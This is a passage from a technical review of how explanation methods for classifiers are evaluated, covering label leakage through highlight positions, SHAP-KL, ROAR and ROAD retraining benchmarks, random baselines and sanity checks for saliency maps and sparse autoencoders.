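| Selector | Accuracy from the highlight | Accuracy from the remaining words |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Lei and colleagues' method | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Same, but given a predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
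| Given a predicted label, and penalised for leaving evidence behind | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The selector that received a predicted label produced eight-word highlights that were almost as informative as the full review, yet removing those words did no more damage than removing random ones. The highlights were therefore probably conveying the predicted label in some way other than by containing the evidence for it. Repetition in the reviews could partly explain the result, but removing a good highlight should still take away more evidence than removing random words. The same test shows little sign that Lei and colleagues' original method encodes the label on this dataset.

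A selector may highlight punctuation because it predicts the label in the training data, rather than to use it as a code. In *Invariant Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) added commas and full stops to IMDb reviews so that the punctuation mark matched the true label 90% of the time in one half of the training data and 70% of the time in the other. Lei and colleagues' method highlighted the added punctuation in 78.24% of test reviews. Because the punctuation was evidence about the label in the training data, these highlights accurately reflected what the predictor had learned. The fault was in the data, whereas a selector that uses a code creates a correlation that the data did not contain.

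In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg call the broader problem "Trojan explanations", meaning explanations that carry information in ways their users would not expect, such as through the position of the highlight or the number of commas in it. A highlight can still mislead anyone who assumes that its words determine the prediction, even when it is the predictor's only input, which many researchers had taken as a guarantee of faithfulness.

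Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether real highlights carry such information by training a classifier to predict a model's decision from the selection alone, given as a string of ones and zeros with no words. They applied this test to three methods: Lei and colleagues' method, a similar one by Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), and FRESH (2020), which trains the selector and the predictor separately.

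| Selections from | IMDb film reviews | SST-2 film-review sentences | AG News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Lei and colleagues' method | 69.1% | 59.7% | 41.4% |
| Bastings and colleagues' method | not available | 62.8% | 42.4% |
| FRESH | 54.2% | 52.2% | 35.4% |

The selections leaked some information about the predicted label, and the jointly trained methods leaked more than FRESH on these three datasets. On Evidence Inference, a dataset about medical trials, however, the selections from Lei and colleagues' method were no better than chance at revealing the predicted label, and FRESH leaked slightly more.

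A second test predicted the model's decision from only the highlight's length and its counts of capital letters and certain symbols, such as commas and dashes. For Lei and colleagues' method on IMDb, the predictions were correct 57.8% of the time, compared with 51.2% when the same features came from the full reviews. The selector had therefore made these features more informative than they were in the original text.

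These results are much weaker evidence than the one-pixel experiment. A selection can be related to the label for innocent reasons, for example if people tend to put praise and criticism in different parts of a review. Jacovi and Goldberg also acknowledge that the results don't prove that the predictors used this information, only that nothing prevented them from doing so.

Liu and colleagues showed how a selector can create a correlation between the highlight and the label. They use an adversarial attack to search for such correlations, then train the predictor not to learn them. Their method improved on recent methods in experiments with six text and two graph datasets. This suggests that current methods still suffer from this problem, although it does not measure how common full codes are.

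Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a failure that involves no code. For example, a review might read "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it classifies the review as negative, but then highlights "disappointed" to fit that verdict. The predictor also predicts a negative label from the highlighted word. Methods with no jointly trained predictor can be similarly one-sided.

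### Explanations computed for a chosen class

Many popular methods explain one class at a time. If a user asks LIME about the class "positive" for a movie review, words that raise the probability of "positive" get high scores. If the user asks about "negative" for the same review, other words score highest. SHAP scores a feature by how much adding it to a set of other features raises the probability of the chosen class, averaged over many such sets. Grad-CAM, a method for image networks, uses how sensitive the chosen class's score is to patterns inside the network. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath call these methods, along with integrated gradients, class-dependent.

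Their main example is a hospital discharge summary with the phrase "denies chest pain". Suppose the full summary implies a 55% chance of readmission, and the patient was in fact readmitted. An explanation for the true label gives "denies" a low score, because the word makes readmission less likely. The highlight may then include "chest pain" without "denies", so that the chance of readmission appears to be 80%. The numbers are illustrative, but a highlight can in this way make the true label look much more certain than the full text does.

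The paper's first lemma is that an explanation for the true label can predict it better than the full input can. The proof uses a small example with two features, where x₁ is a random number between 0 and 1 and x₂ is always 0.5. The label is 1 with probability (x₁ + x₂)/2 and 0 otherwise, so if x₁ is 0.2, the label is 1 with probability 0.35.

The explainer has access to the true label and can show one feature. If the label is 0, it shows x₁, and the evaluator correctly gives label 0 a probability of 65%. If the label is 1, it shows x₂, which is constant and so carries no information. The evaluator then gives label 1 a probability of 50%, although the correct probability given both features is only 35%. For other values of x₁, the explainer likewise shows x₁ when it favours the true label and x₂ otherwise. The evaluator's probability for the true label is therefore never lower than it would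 be with both features, and is sometimes higher.

Unlike the MNIST code, this leak works on an evaluator that uses only the values of the visible features and ignores how the explainer chose them. An evaluator that also used the selection policy would predict the true label with about 81% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for the best guess from the full input. The explainer shows x₁ only when its value favours the true label, so a visible 0.2 would mean that the label is certainly 0.

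### True class or predicted class

The obvious fix is to explain the predicted class instead. The predicted class depends only on the input, so by the second lemma the highlight cannot, on average, predict the true label better than the full input does.

The predicted class can still look more certain than it should. The third lemma states that for some inputs, the highlight gives the predicted class a higher probability than the full input does. In the proof's example, x₁ has an 80% chance of being 1 and x₂ has a 50% chance. Class 1 has a probability of 100% when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and 50% otherwise. The model always predicts class 1. The explainer shows x₁ if it is 1, and x₂ otherwise.

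| x₁ | x₂ | Feature shown | Probability of class 1 from the highlight | Probability from the full input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x₁ | 75% | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | x₁ | 75% | 100% |
| 0 | 1 | x₂ | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | x₂ | 90% | 50% |

The highlight overstates the predicted class in the first and last rows, which account for half of all inputs. But because the predicted class is always 1, a method that does not use classes at all could produce the same highlights. The lemma therefore shows that a highlight for the predicted class can overstate it, but not that methods which take the class into account do so more than others.

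### SHAP-KL

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath propose methods that aim to preserve the probabilities of all the classes, which they call distribution-aware. One of these is SHAP-KL. Ordinary SHAP judges a set of features S by the probability it gives to the chosen class. SHAP-KL judges it by

v(S) = −KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x_S) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence here measures how far the class probabilities given only the features in S are from those given the full input x, and is zero if they are identical. As in ordinary SHAP, a feature's score is the average increase in v when it is added to a set of other features. A word such as "denies" can therefore score highly even though it counts against the predicted class, because leaving it out would distort the probabilities.

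In the example from the third lemma, an explainer that chose the single feature with the smallest divergence would never overstate the predicted class's probability. It would show x₂ when both features are 1 and x₁ when both are 0. In each case the highlight would give class 1 a probability of 50%, the same as the full input. When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, it would show x₂, and the highlight would give the predicted class 90% instead of 100%.

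### Results on clinical data

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath compared ten explanation methods on three medical tasks: detecting a heart-conduction fault from electrocardiograms (ECGs), grading diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and predicting readmission within 30 days from discharge summaries. They revealed each method's highest-ranked features step by step to an evaluator trained on inputs with random parts hidden. At each step they recorded the log probability the evaluator gave the true label.

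In the first experiment, the class-dependent methods explained the true label. On all three tasks, many of them gave the evaluator a better score with some of the features than with all of them, as the first lemma allows. An imperfect evaluator could also cause this gain, for example if it handled short highlights better than full inputs. But SHAP-KL and its faster version, FastSHAP-KL, cannot leak the true label in this way, so any gain in their scores must come from the evaluator's errors. They showed a slight gain in two cases, but it was smaller than that of the class-dependent methods, so leakage of the true label probably caused most of the latter's gain.

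In the second experiment, the class-dependent methods explained the predicted class. The scores below are averages over highlights of all sizes, and values closer to zero are better. SHAP-S, a version of SHAP, is the fairest comparison with SHAP-KL because both use the same evaluator.

| Method | ECGs | Retinal images | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
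| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| REAL-X | −0.068 | −1.879 | not available |
| SHAP-S | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| SHAP | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |
| LIME | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.069 | −1.988 | not available |
| Integrated gradients | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |

The distribution-aware methods (the first three rows) did better on average on the ECGs and the retinal images, and the class-dependent methods did better on the discharge summaries. The differences there are small, and the confidence intervals of SHAP-KL and LIME overlap. On the ECGs, Grad-CAM was about as good as SHAP-KL.

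The retinal results are hard to interpret. The test images were spread evenly over five grades, so an evaluator that gave each grade a probability of 20% would score −1.609, and most methods in the table scored about the same or worse. One possible reason is that the evaluator was trained on a dataset in which 73.5% of images were normal, so it gave the normal grade far too high a probability on the test images. SHAP-KL had a clearer advantage on CIFAR-10, a collection of everyday images in ten classes, where it scored −1.008 against −1.461 for SHAP-S.

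These scores record the probability of the true label, so they don't directly measure leakage of the predicted label. A direct test would compare, for each input, the predicted class's probability given the highlight with its probability given the full input. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath conclude that distribution-aware methods are preferable to explanations of the true label, but that it is unclear whether they are better than explanations of the predicted label.

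They also describe a use that suits class-dependent methods. A chemist who wants to know which parts of a molecule help it stop bacteria growing can ask about the same class, "inhibits growth", for every molecule. The choice of class then doesn't depend on whether a particular molecule works, so it reveals nothing about that molecule's label.

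## Does deleting the highlighted features and retraining catch the leak?

Deleting the highlighted features and retraining doesn't specifically identify label leakage, but it usually gives a position code a bad score. In the best-known test, ROAR (Hooker and colleagues), the retrained network can learn to recognise which pixels are missing. If the highlight encodes the label, the positions of the missing pixels reveal the label. A benchmark that instead keeps the highlight and deletes everything else wrongly rewards the code.

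### How ROAR works

ROAR deletes the pixels that a method ranks highest, retrains a network on the altered images and rates the method higher the more accuracy falls. Hooker and colleagues replace the deleted pixels with the average colour, and make separate copies of the dataset with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced. For each copy, they train five networks from scratch and average their accuracy on the altered test images.

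Retraining is meant to keep unfamiliar input from affecting the score. Hooker and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features were informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last. Accuracy fell early without retraining, even though only uninformative features had been removed, but with retraining it held steady until all the uninformative features, 75% of the total, were gone.

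If accuracy doesn't fall, Hooker and colleagues see two possible reasons, that the deleted pixels were useless to the model or that other pixels contain the same information. Label leakage is a third possible reason. The deleted pixels may have mattered, but the new network can infer the label from which pixels are missing.

### Which way the error goes

Suppose the left and right halves of every image show the same animal, either a cat or a dog. A classifier given both halves predicts the true label 90% of the time, which is the best any network can do, and a network given only one half is correct 80% of the time. One explainer always highlights the left half. Another uses a position code, highlighting the left half when the classifier predicts "cat" and the right half when it predicts "dog".

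| Highlight | Accuracy after deleting the highlight (lower is better) | Accuracy after keeping only the highlight (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the left half | 80% | 80% |
| Left for "cat", right for "dog" | 90% | 90% |

With the position code, the retrained network can predict "cat" whenever the left half is blank. It then reproduces the classifier's predictions, including the mistakes, and is right 90% of the time. Because deletion doesn't lower accuracy, ROAR ranks the code below a highlight that ignores the image. If the benchmark instead keeps the highlighted features and deletes the rest, the same 90% accuracy makes the code look perfect.

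Pruthi and colleagues write that an explainer could game ROAR by using a different preset ordering of pixels for each prediction. This would work on benchmarks that keep the highlighted features, but the position code, which is such an ordering, makes the ROAR score worse. Any set of preset orderings does the same if they leave visibly different gaps and the new network learns to tell them apart, because the network can then recover the prediction and be as accurate as the original classifier.

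In an experiment by Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, ROAR penalised a position code but not two other kinds of encoding explanation. They built images from four patches, two of plain colour and two showing a cat or a dog, and one colour determined which animal decided the label. Their ROAR score is the retrained network's average loss, so higher is better, and guessing gives 0.69. The position code scored 0.51, compared with 0.59 for always highlighting the same animal patch and 0.69 for the best explanation. The comparison is not exact, because the explanations delete different patches. The other two kinds of encoding explanation also scored 0.69.

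ROAR can also penalise good explanations. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A sensible method highlights the object. Deleting the object leaves a blank area on the same side, so the retrained network still gets the answer right and the method scores poorly.

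### How much the shape of the mask reveals

Rong and colleagues separate what the remaining pixels reveal from what the mask reveals. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the deleted pixels, and x′ the altered image. The mutual information I(x′; C) is the amount that x′ reveals about C, in bits, and it limits how accurate a retrained network can be. They show that

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

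The first term on the right is what the altered image reveals about the class to someone who already knows the mask. Rong and colleagues want the benchmark to measure this term. The second term is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The third term, which they call the mitigator, is what the mask would add about the class for someone who already has the altered image. It is zero if the mask is plainly visible in that image.

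With a position code, two equally common classes and a classifier that is always right, the mask determines the class, so the first term is 0 and the second is 1 bit. If the deleted pixels all have one recognisable colour, the third term is also 0. The total is then 1 bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy whatever the remaining pixels show.

To find out how much real masks reveal, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, using CIFAR-10 images and eight explanation methods. When the masks came from integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, which averages the scores over several noisy copies of an image, the network identified the true class almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. A second, small network could tell almost perfectly which pixels had been replaced by a constant colour, so the mitigator was close to zero.

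A mask that follows the outline of a horse reveals the class by its shape, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that the method had developed an arbitrary code. But whether the mask contains an outline or a code, the retrained network can be accurate without using the values of the remaining pixels, and the benchmark is supposed to measure what those values contain.

### Hiding the mask

Rong and colleagues address this by filling the gaps so that they are hard to detect. Their method, noisy linear imputation, sets each deleted pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves for all their values together. It then adds a little random noise so that the filled pixels are not exact averages, which a network could learn to detect.

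They tested the effect by comparing two deletion orders. ROAR deletes the most important pixels first, and in this order leakage lowers a method's score. Deleting the least important pixels first keeps the highlighted ones, so leakage raises the score. If leakage is strong, a method whose mask reveals the class should do badly in the first order and well in the second. With constant-colour filling, the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients was the worst of four related methods in the first order and the best in the second. With the new filling, it was the best in both.

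The table gives rank correlations between the rankings of all eight methods, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

| Rankings compared | Constant colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
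| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Rong and colleagues dropped retraining because it now made little difference to the rankings. The resulting benchmark, ROAD ("remove and debias"), evaluates one method in about 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR. Without retraining, the evaluator also can't learn a code from the masks.

Agreement between the two orders improved greatly, but 0.61 is still far from 1. Rong and colleagues note that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since one method may be better at finding important pixels and another at finding irrelevant ones. Agreement also doesn't show that the shared ranking is right.

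In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found a bias that ROAD does not remove. They deleted 90% of each image in a dataset of bird photographs, using two random methods that did not depend on the label. The retrained network's accuracy was 61.95% when they deleted scattered pixels but only 5.33% when they deleted one solid rectangle. Scattered deletion leaves fragments of every part of the bird, while a large rectangle may cover all of it.

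Blurring a method's scores makes the deleted area more solid, so it should improve the result. Song and colleagues tested this in 81 comparisons across three datasets, and blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of them and the ROAD result in 78. Blurring uses only the existing scores, so it can't add information about the model. Song and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from leakage through the mask, but blurring can still be used to game ROAR in the intended direction, and it requires no code.

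ROAD is still used to control for leakage. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that standard deletion tests can leak information through the shape of the removed pixels, and reports ROAD scores for three ImageNet classifiers to reduce this effect.

### Keeping the highlight instead

Hooker and colleagues also tried the reverse of ROAR, called "keep and retrain", in which high accuracy is good, but it separated the methods poorly. Puzzlingly, networks could learn almost equally well from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring pixels. This was clearest for SmoothGrad applied to plain gradients on Birdsnap, another set of bird photographs. A network trained on only the top-scoring 10% of pixels reached 64.64% accuracy, and one trained on only the lowest-scoring 10% reached 65.02%. The full images gave 66.65%, and a random 10% of pixels gave about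 38%.

Leakage through the mask would explain why both ends of the ranking did so well. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, attribute this instead to the sign of the scores. Many methods give a pixel a negative score if it counts against the class. These pixels may be highly informative, but they rank last, so ROAR leaves them in place.

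Their proof shows that deletion can make these pixels more informative. Suppose a vertical stroke appears in both 1s and 7s, and counts towards "1" and against "7". When the benchmark deletes the top-scoring pixels, the stroke disappears from the 1s but stays in the 7s. A network trained on the altered images can then learn that a vertical stroke means "7". Cai and colleagues call this residual information, but it is also a form of label leakage, because choosing which pixels to delete created a correlation that was not in the original images.

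They tested integrated gradients on handwritten digits with 90% of the pixels removed. Accuracy was 97.02% after deleting the top-scoring pixels and 98.99% after keeping only those pixels, compared with 78.62% for random removal. They conclude that benchmarks should keep the highlighted pixels instead of deleting them. But keeping them can create the same kind of correlation in reverse. The stroke stays in the 1s and disappears from the 7s, so it becomes a perfect sign of "1", and the benchmark rewards leakage that it would have penalized under deletion.

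Hooker and colleagues' results give some support to the explanation based on signs. When they squared the SmoothGrad scores before averaging, which moves strongly negative pixels to the top of the ranking, accuracy on Birdsnap after deleting the top 90% of pixels fell from 65.02% to 12.40%. But squaring also produced masks that covered whole objects, and Song and colleagues' results suggest that this alone would lower accuracy. Training a network on the masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did, would help distinguish these explanations, but Cai and colleagues did not include that control.

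They also propose retraining only the classifier's last layer, which takes less compute. This limits what the evaluator can learn from the masks, but the last layer can still learn to associate a remaining stroke with a class.

### Highlights in text

*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that ROAD's filling method applies only to images, because it depends on neighbouring pixels being similar. In text, a word between "poorly" and "slow" can't be replaced with an average of the two.

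A more general approach is to draw the missing values at random from what is likely given the visible ones, but this can still leak the label. Ellinson and colleagues argue that it can't, because the filled-in inputs have the same distribution as real ones, so no predictor can distinguish them. For a counterexample, suppose each input is three coin tosses and the label is the first toss. The selector shows only the second toss if it matches the first, and otherwise shows only the third. Fresh tosses replace the hidden ones. The filled-in inputs have the same distribution as ordinary triples of tosses, which hides the shape of the mask. But because the selector used the label to choose which toss to show, the second toss now matches the label 75% of the time instead of 50%.

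FRESH is a method for text that avoids filling altogether. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, designed it as a classifier that comes with its own explanations. It has three parts:

1. A support model trains on the full texts. Attention or gradients then give each word a score.
2. An extractor keeps either the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring continuous passage.
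3. A separate classifier trains on the extracted words alone, and receives only extracted words at test time.

FRESH therefore keeps the highlighted features. Puli and colleagues describe it as a test that deletes them and predicts the label from the rest, so their conclusions about FRESH apply to that test, not to the method Jain and colleagues published.

On some tasks, the final classifier did nearly as well as one given the full text. On film reviews, it had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.94 with 30% of the words, compared with 0.95 for the full text. The gap was larger on single sentences from film reviews, where the best version scored 0.81 with 20% of the words, compared with 0.90 for the full text.

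These scores can't rule out a code, because the final classifier trains on the highlights and could learn, for example, the punctuation code. A position code is harder to use because the classifier receives the extracted words without the gaps between them, but the classifier might still learn to tell the opening of a review from the passage that follows. Training the two models separately does prevent the extractor from adapting its choices to what the classifier has learned.

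Jain and colleagues also asked people to classify 100 film reviews from the extracted passages. These people had no training on the highlights, so they could not have learned a private code. They classified 92% of the reviews correctly, compared with 84% when they saw a random passage of the same length. But people can't tell from the passage alone whether the extractor left out opposing evidence. The support model processes the whole review before the extractor chooses a passage, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't readily explain why it selected a particular one.

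## What does a random baseline show, and what does it miss?

A random baseline shows how well an explanation can score by highlighting words or pixels at random, in the same amount per input as the method under test. If the method scores no better, its highlights were no more useful to the evaluator than random ones. But random highlights don't encode the class label, so a method could beat the baseline by encoding it.

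### How much any fragment reveals

Treviso and Martins included a random baseline in their communication game, where a linear "layperson" model tries to recover a classifier's predicted label from a few words. For the same classifier, one explainer sent the words with the highest attention weights, and another sent the same number of random words from the same text. The random score measures how much a few random words reveal about the predicted label.

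If a method scores s% and random words score r%, the method closes this share of the gap between random and perfect:

(s − r) / (100 − r)

On IMDb, for example, attention closes (93.06 − 67.30) / (100 − 67.30), or about 79%.

| Dataset | Words sent | Random | Attention | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 10 | 67.30% | 93.06% | 79% |
| AG News articles | 10 | 92.38% | 97.59% | 68% |
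| Yelp reviews | 10 | 58.27% | 81.00% | 54% |
| SST film-review sentences | 5 | 69.41% | 84.18% | 48% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 4 | 75.83% | 78.66% | 12% |

Attention has its highest raw score on AG News, but ten random words from a news article are usually enough to identify the predicted topic. Its score on IMDb is lower but improves more on the random baseline, probably because most words in a film review express no opinion. The raw scores for SNLI and Yelp are about two points apart, but attention closes more than half the gap on Yelp and about an eighth of it on SNLI.

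On SNLI, the layperson also sees the second sentence of each pair, and it can recover about 74% of predictions from that sentence without any message. Four random words add about 2 points, and four attention words add about 5. Most of the 78.66% therefore comes from the second sentence rather than the explanation.

The comparison is fair only if the random baseline has as many words as the explanation. Bastings and colleagues' method, which highlights a variable number of words, scored 94.72% on IMDb with an average of 24 words. Ten random words are the wrong baseline for it because 24 would probably reveal more. The method also explains a different classifier, whose predictions may be easier or harder to recover. There is no simple correction for length either, because Treviso and Martins found that the success rate first rises and then falls as messages get longer.

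### Real methods that lost to random

Hooker and colleagues included a random ranking in ROAR, their delete-and-retrain test, to find out whether popular methods are better than guessing. They also included a Sobel filter, a fixed formula that marks the edges in an image without using the classifier. The table shows the accuracy of networks retrained after 90% of the pixels were deleted. Lower accuracy is supposed to mean that the deleted pixels were more important.

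| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% | 68.37% | 38.12% |
| Sobel filter | 65.94% | 69.58% | 44.33% |
| Gradients | 66.75% | 78.36% | 56.08% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 80.87% | 60.30% |
| Guided backprop | 70.38% | 75.69% | 59.76% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% | 8.34% | 12.40% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 15.69% | 9.23% |

Guided backprop is a version of the gradient method that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared gradients, while VarGrad takes their variance.

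Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backprop all did worse than random on all three datasets. Hooker and colleagues write that this was true at every deletion level, but their figures show that guided backprop was slightly better than random on each dataset when 10% of the pixels were deleted, for example 72.29% against 72.65% on ImageNet. Squaring the scores, so that strongly negative pixels also count as important, made all three methods slightly better than random.

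This doesn't necessarily mean these methods are worse than guessing. ROAR can penalise a method for the shape of its masks, as Rong and colleagues showed, or for giving informative pixels negative scores, as Cai and colleagues argue. Neither problem affects random deletion, because a random mask is unrelated to the class.

Whether a method beats random also depends on whether the test deletes or keeps the top-ranked pixels. When Hooker and colleagues kept the top 10% of ImageNet pixels and deleted the rest, so that higher accuracy was better, random pixels gave 63.60%. Gradients (67.63%), integrated gradients (70.38%) and guided backprop (71.03%) now all beat random. VarGrad, which had the best ImageNet result in the deletion test, scored 53.38%, well below random.

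Tests that use the original classifier without retraining show a similar disagreement. In Pruthi and colleagues' results, random words scored 0.29 on sufficiency, where lower is better. Gradient × input did worse, at 0.33, as did DeepLIFT, which compares the input with a blank reference, at 0.39. On comprehensiveness, where higher is better, both methods scored 0.06, slightly better than random words at 0.04.

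For images, a random baseline should match the shape of a highlight as well as its size. Song and colleagues found that deleting a solid rectangle lowers accuracy far more than deleting scattered pixels, so a method that highlights solid areas could beat a baseline of scattered random pixels by a wide margin without finding anything important.

Song and colleagues also measured how fragmented each method's masks were. Across three datasets and three deletion levels, fragmentation alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) gives some independent support. On CIFAR-10, deleting pixels chosen by integrated gradients or guided backprop caused no loss of accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone, while methods with smoother maps did better. Smoothing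 the map of the paper's own method brought its result closer to the best ones. A fairer baseline might delete from each image the area that the method highlighted in another, randomly chosen image, which would preserve the area's size and shape.

### Random highlights in a study with people

Pruthi and colleagues also used random highlights as a control in a study of 30 crowdworkers, who were in three groups that saw highlights from LIME, from attention or from a random selection. Each worker received 60 film reviews. In 40 of them, highlights supposedly explained the classifier's prediction. The worker then had to guess the classifier's predictions on the other 20, without highlights.

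| Highlights during learning | Predictions guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| Random | 75.0% |
| Attention | 69.0% |
| LIME | 68.0% |

The random group did best, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the highlights had no effect, was 0.14 for random against attention, 0.35 for random against LIME and 0.87 for LIME against attention. If the groups were of equal size, each made 200 guesses, and the gap between random and attention is only 12 guesses. Workers within each group also varied a lot.

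The study therefore doesn't show that random highlights are better, or that real ones are useless. It was too small to detect a modest benefit. It also had no group without highlights, so it can't show whether any kind of highlight helped or hindered people. An earlier study by Hase and Bansal, in which people learned from 16 or 32 examples, found no significant differences between explanation methods either.

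The scores suggest that workers were not simply judging the reviews correctly. The classifier was wrong on half of the 60 reviews, so a worker who did that would have matched the classifier on about half. The workers may have learned something about the classifier from the examples. But reviews that mislead a classifier, such as sarcastic ones, may also mislead people, which would produce matching mistakes without any learning.

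### Randomising the model instead

Beating random highlights doesn't show that an explanation depends on the classifier. Song and colleagues give an example with two features, where the label always equals the first feature and the second is irrelevant. A ranking that always puts the first feature on top gets a perfect ROAR score, because deleting that feature removes all information about the label. This ranking beats a random one, but it would get the same score for any classifier, including one that had wrongly learned to rely on the second feature.

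Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed checks for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They keep the explanation method and randomise what it is supposed to explain:

- **Random parameters.** Replace the trained network's parameters with random numbers and compute the explanation again. If it hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned.
- **Random labels.** Train another network on the same inputs with the labels shuffled, so that there is no real relationship to learn. If its explanations resemble those of the original network, they can't depend much on the relationship between inputs and labels.

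A Sobel filter fails both checks because it ignores the network and produces the same edges every time. The trivial explanation, which encodes the predicted label in the position of its highlight, would often pass, because randomising the network changes many of its predictions and so moves the highlight. This explanation does depend on the model, but only through the predicted label. Model randomisation can therefore detect an explanation that ignores the classifier, but not label leakage.

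Researchers have recently applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for studying language models. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal activity as a combination of a few "latents" out of many thousands, in the hope that each latent stands for a recognisable concept. In a common test, a language model reads passages in which a latent is active and writes a short description of the latent. A language model then uses the description to predict where the latent is active in other text. As in other explanation benchmarks, the description scores well if it allows good predictions.

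Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on Pythia language models and on copies with random parameters. The trained and random versions of the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, had overlapping scores, but the random versions of smaller models scored lower than the trained ones. Scores were close to chance in a control that gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared.

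The random networks scored well because they still responded to each word in a consistent way. For example, one latent was active on "small" and another on "tasks". These patterns are easy to describe and predict. In the trained models' later layers, latents responded to a wider range of words, but the average score didn't reflect this. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score isn't enough to show that autoencoders learn something from trained models, not that autoencoders learn nothing from them.

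*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a trained language model but restricted parts of the autoencoder to random values. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for full training, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of editing facts in the model. But the baseline that came closest to full training was only partly random. Each latent's direction could move away from its random starting point as long as the cosine similarity between the two stayed at 0.8 or above. At that limit, 36% (1 − 0.8²) of the direction's squared length comes from training. With completely fixed directions, the editing score was only 0.57 to 0.62. On a reconstruction test, full training scored 0.85, the partly random version 0.79 and the fixed version 0.58. These tests can therefore detect some of what training adds, although a partly random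 autoencoder scores close to a fully trained one.

### A random explanation contains no code

A random selection is unrelated to the predicted label, so an evaluator can use only the words or pixels in the selection. When a method beats this baseline, the comparison doesn't show whether the higher score comes from better evidence, a code for the label or one-sided selection.

L2X's one-pixel highlights of handwritten digits are an extreme case. One random pixel reveals very little about a digit, so L2X would have beaten a random baseline by a large margin, even though its advantage came almost entirely from encoding the label in its choice of pixel.

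The game's SNLI results show the same weakness. People often couldn't make sense of the jointly trained explainer's messages, yet it scored 93.5% on a sample of 200 examples. That closes about 73% of the gap between the random baseline and a perfect score, compared with 12% for attention, so it looks like a far better explainer than attention by this measure.

Even ordinary attention highlights may owe some of their advantage to how the words are selected. On IMDb, the layperson predicted the true label correctly 89.46% of the time from ten attention words, compared with 88.96% for a linear model of the same kind trained on all the words in each review. Attention may simply have removed distracting words. Its choice of words may also pass on conclusions that the linear model couldn't have reached by itself, because attention is part of the classifier, which has read the whole review in order.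 The random score for the true label, 66.67%, is consistent with both possibilities.

A random baseline can help detect highlights that encode the label if the benchmark also tests the text that remains after the highlights are deleted. If highlights are much better than random ones when kept, deleting them should also hurt prediction more than deleting random ones. In Yu and colleagues' test on beer reviews, this was not true of the highlights from the selector that received a predicted label.

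To test whether a benchmark rewards codes for the class label, researchers need to add a trivial explanation that contains such a code and doesn't try to select evidence. Suppose random highlights score 67%, a new method scores 90% and the trivial explanation scores 100%. A code could then account for the method's entire 23-point lead over random. If the trivial explanation instead scores 67%, the benchmark does not reward that code, and the lead must have another source.

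The trivial explanation's score relative to random varies with the test:

- **Above random** if the evaluator can learn the code, as when it trains on the highlighted words and can see their positions.
- **Level with random** if the evaluator can't read the code, as in Pruthi and colleagues' tests with the original classifier.
- **Below random** in a delete-and-retrain test if the new network can read the label from the gaps.

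A trivial explanation tests only the code it uses to signal the label. In Treviso and Martins' game, for instance, a punctuation code could earn a perfect score even if a position code scored little better than random.

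## Can a separately trained evaluator catch the leak?

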